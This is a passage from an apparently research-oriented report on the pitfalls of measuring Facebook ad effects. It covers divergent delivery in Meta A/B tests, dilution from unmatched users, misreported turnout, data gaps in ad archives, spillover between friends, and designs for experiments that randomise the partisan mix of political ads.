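1. The platform randomly splits the audience, so that one half can receive only ad A and the other only ad B. According to Meta's *Split Testing*, a guide updated in March 2026, nobody is in both groups. At this point the two halves are alike.
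2. Within each half, the ad competes in the usual auctions. The delivery system looks for people likely to respond to that particular ad, so ads A and B reach different kinds of people.
3. The platform adds up the responses from everyone each ad reached. The difference between the totals reflects both the ads and the people.

*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) shows that this can make the worse ad look better. The table applies the paper's numbers to a campaign that wants people to sign up for its newsletter. Only some of the campaign's audience follow political news.

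| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sign-ups per 100 news followers | 31 | 29 |
| Extra sign-ups per 100 other people | 12 | 8 |
| News followers' share of the people reached | 42% | 74% |
| Extra sign-ups per 100 people reached | 20 | 24 |

Ad A works better on both news followers and other people, but ad B appears to work better because the platform showed it mostly to news followers, who sign up more readily whichever ad they see. If news followers made up 57 per cent of both audiences, ad A would come out ahead, 23 to 20. The campaign cannot correct for the difference because the platform does not report who follows the news.

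Braun and Schwartz found divergent delivery in their work for the City of Detroit, which wanted to know which ads would attract job applicants. Although the targeting was the same, women made up 52.2 per cent of the people who received ads showing a domestic violence officer and 47.4 per cent of those who received ads showing a male patrol officer. Braun and Schwartz could see the difference only because Facebook reports gender, and they warn that balance on gender and age would not prove that the audiences were alike in other ways.

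They had also used a version of the test in which Facebook withheld each ad from a random group of the people it would otherwise have reached. This gives a fair estimate of each ad's effect on its own audience, but the two estimates still aren't comparable because the audiences differ.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the problem is. Three of the five researchers were full-time Meta employees and a fourth worked there part-time, which gave the team access to data that outsiders lack. The team compared audiences on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to summarise each user's behaviour, and counted how often the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. For gender, that is about the difference between an audience that is 45 per cent male and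 one that is 55 per cent male.

| Type of test | Number of tests | Differences above 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ads compared with no ads | 3,204 | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 22% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, aimed at conversions such as sales | Not given | 14.4% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, aimed at awareness | 612 | 5.1% |

The 22 per cent figure overstates the effect of delivery, because it includes tests in which the advertiser deliberately gave the two ads different audiences or budgets. The last two rows are a better guide, since both ads in each test had the same goal, target audience, budget and bid. By this measure, Detroit's gender gap was small, at about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 for the partisan gap that Ali and colleagues found between the Trump and Sanders ads.

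Burtch and colleagues recommend asking for reach instead of clicks or sales, limiting how often each person sees the ad, choosing by hand where it appears, and keeping the budget, bids, schedule and target audience identical. They found no clear imbalance in tests that met similar criteria, but these were only 20 advertisers' tests and one run by a member of the team. They also suggest checking the audiences' age and gender for early signs of imbalance, but do not claim that any of this guarantees a fair comparison.

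The recommended settings may not be enough for partisan ads. Ali and colleagues' reach test already used several of them, and the Trump ad still reached 59 per cent more conservatives on the first day than the Sanders ad did. Meta's system has changed since 2019, and two ads for the same shop probably differ less than ads for rival candidates. So the settings are sensible, but researchers would need to test them on political ads before relying on them.

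Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, object that studies using these tests "lack true random assignment of ads to consumers". The American Marketing Association's summary of Braun and Schwartz's work is less critical of the tests than of people who present them as balanced experiments. A campaign can use the result as it stands if it only wants to know which ad will get more sign-ups on Facebook, because Facebook will deliver the winning ad in much the same way afterwards. Without random assignment, however, researchers can't use the result to determine which message is more persuasive.

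The main turnout results from the Acronym and Texas studies come from comparing whole randomly assigned groups, so divergent delivery does not undermine them. But Haenschen's comparison between issues still combines the effect of the message with how well Facebook found people to show it to.

### When the ads do not reach everyone

Comparing whole groups dilutes the effect when some people never receive the ads. Suppose Acronym's ads raised turnout by 0.5 percentage points among the 60 per cent of its treatment group whom Facebook matched to accounts, and did nothing for the rest. The average effect across the whole group would be

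0.60 × 0.5 = 0.3 points.

According to the sample-size formula, an experiment would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the half-point effect if every ad reached its target, and 436,000 per group if the match rate were 60 per cent.

Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing the measured effect by 0.6, but they have to divide the margin of error too, so the estimate is no more informative than before. Acronym's interval for average turnout, from −0.30 to +0.17 points, becomes about −0.5 to +0.3 for the people matched.

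Mistaken matches dilute the effect further. If a fifth of Facebook's matches had been wrong, the ads could have reached only 48 per cent of the treatment group, and the average effect in the example would fall to 0.24 points. If misdirected ads also reached 5 per cent of the control group, the gap in exposure between the two groups would be 43 percentage points instead of 60, and the measured effect would be about 0.2 points.

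Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem on Facebook because Meta removed the ads directly from participants' accounts. But this method limited the study to people who agreed to take part.

### Missing data on votes, prices and parties

Ballots are secret, so researchers have to ask people how they voted. Some people who did not vote say they did, which can make the effect of ads on turnout look smaller even if the ads do not change how honestly people answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people vote, and half of the other 40 claim they did. Reported turnout is 80 per cent. If ads then bring two of the non-voters to the polls, actual turnout rises by 2 points, but reported turnout rises by only 1, because one of the two would have claimed to have voted anyway.

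Voter files avoid this problem for turnout, but official figures on vote choice cover only whole areas, so a change among the few people who noticed an ad is easy to miss.

Information about the ads is also incomplete, despite the size of the public archives. Bär and colleagues cite a count of over 2.5 million political ads published on Facebook and Instagram worldwide between August 2020 and December 2022. But ad costs are uncertain, so Allcott and colleagues had to use the midpoints of Meta's ranges to estimate a price of $25.10 per thousand impressions. If the true price was $20, their estimate of 14 net votes per $1,000 would rise to about 18, and its upper limit would rise from 30 to 37.

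The archives also give little detail about where ads ran and who could see them. campaigntracker.app's *Midterms*, an atlas of advertising in the 2026 US elections, estimates local spending on each targeting option by applying the option's share of an advertiser's overall budget to the advertiser's estimated spending in that place. If an advertiser used 20 per cent of its budget to target hunters and spent about $50,000 in Texas, the atlas would show $10,000 for hunters in Texas, even if the ads for hunters had run only in Ohio. The atlas labels these figures as estimates and warns that targeting is not the same as delivery. It has no data from X and only partial data from Reddit, and Meta does not disclose who belongs to an advertiser's custom audiences.

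The most serious gap in research on partisan skew is the lack of data on which party voters support. Acronym's researchers had no registration data for most voters, so they relied on scores that predicted support for Trump. Mistakes in such scores make opposite effects look more alike. If ads raise one side's turnout by 0.5 percentage points and lower the other's by 0.5, the true difference is 1 point. If the scores put 20 per cent of each group on the wrong side, the measured difference shrinks to 0.6 points. Germany has no public register of party supporters.

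### Rival campaigns, friends and later elections

Two opposing parties' ads can both be effective without changing the election result. Suppose each party's ads would win it 20,000 votes if the other party did not advertise, and the effects cancel out when both do. Removing all the ads would not change the margin, but a party that stopped alone would lose 20,000 votes. Both parties can therefore be right to keep buying ads, even if the ads together do not affect who wins.

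Allcott and colleagues dealt with this by estimating effects separately for each party's supporters. To turn the results into votes per dollar, they assumed that an ad from the other party has an equal and opposite effect. If ads from a person's own party have the stronger effect, the true return is lower than they estimated. The Acronym experiment avoids the problem because it tested only one side's ads.

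Conversation between friends also hides some of the ads' effect. Suppose ads raise turnout by 1 point in the treatment group, and people in that group persuade enough friends in the control group to raise turnout there by 0.4 points. The measured effect would be only 0.6 points.

Assigning whole towns or postal areas to the ads keeps more of those friends in the same group, but it greatly increases the sample needed. People in the same area tend to vote alike, so a thousand neighbours provide less information than a thousand people from across the country. The sample has to grow by a factor of

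1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each area and ρ measures how alike they are. With 1,000 people per area and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting 1.5 points would then take 191,000 people per group instead of 17,400. Data on how each area voted in the past can reduce this considerably, as they did in Florida.

Effects that build up over years are even harder to measure. Suppose each election's ads increase affective polarisation by 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 157,000 people per group to detect that, several times more than in the ad-removal study. After five elections, the total would be 0.05 if nothing faded. If half of the effect faded between one election and the next, the total could never exceed 0.02. How fast the effects fade therefore matters as much as their initial size, but the ad-removal study measured polarisation only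 once after the election. To find out, researchers would have to keep political ads out of some people's feeds for years, and many participants would leave the study or close their accounts.

### An experiment on the partisan mix of ads

To find out whether one-sided exposure matters, researchers would need to hold the number of political ads fixed and randomise their partisan mix, which none of the studies in the comparison table did. Suppose users normally see ten political ads a week, nine of them from their own party. The control group would keep that mix, while the treatment group would see five ads from each party. Both groups would see ten ads, so a difference in their attitudes or votes would come from the mix.

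Researchers would need to choose the replacement ads carefully. In 2020, same-party ads were more often requests for money than other-party ads were, so swapping them at random would change the ads' purpose as well as their party. They could replace each ad with one of the same purpose and tone, or vary tone separately to learn whether hostile ads have a different effect.

Even this experiment would not separate the effects of the platform's choices from those of the advertisers'. That would require another group, to whom the platform delivered ads without using its predictions, showing each ad to a random selection of the people the advertiser had targeted. If a campaign targeted an audience that was 80 per cent its own supporters, and Meta's system delivered the ad to one that was 90 per cent supporters, random delivery would bring the share back to 80 per cent. Comparing this group with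 people who received ads in the usual way would show the effect of delivery skew alone.

Reducing same-party ads from nine in ten to eight in ten would probably have a very small effect on polarisation, because much of the one-sidedness would remain. If a reduction from nine to five changed polarisation by 0.02 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it. If the effect shrank in proportion, a reduction from nine to eight would change polarisation by 0.005 standard deviations, and the experiment would need about 627,000 people per group.

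Only the platform could randomise delivery on that scale. Researchers might be able to run the simpler experiment without the platform's help by using a browser extension. Piccardi and colleagues used one to reorder posts on X, but their study had only 1,256 participants, and a similar extension would miss ads in the mobile apps.

Experiments with political ads also raise an ethical problem because, as Bär and colleagues warn, they can undermine fair elections if they withhold campaign information from some voters or favour one party. Researchers could reduce that risk by pairing each Democrat with a Republican and exchanging ads between them, so that each party still received the same total number of impressions.
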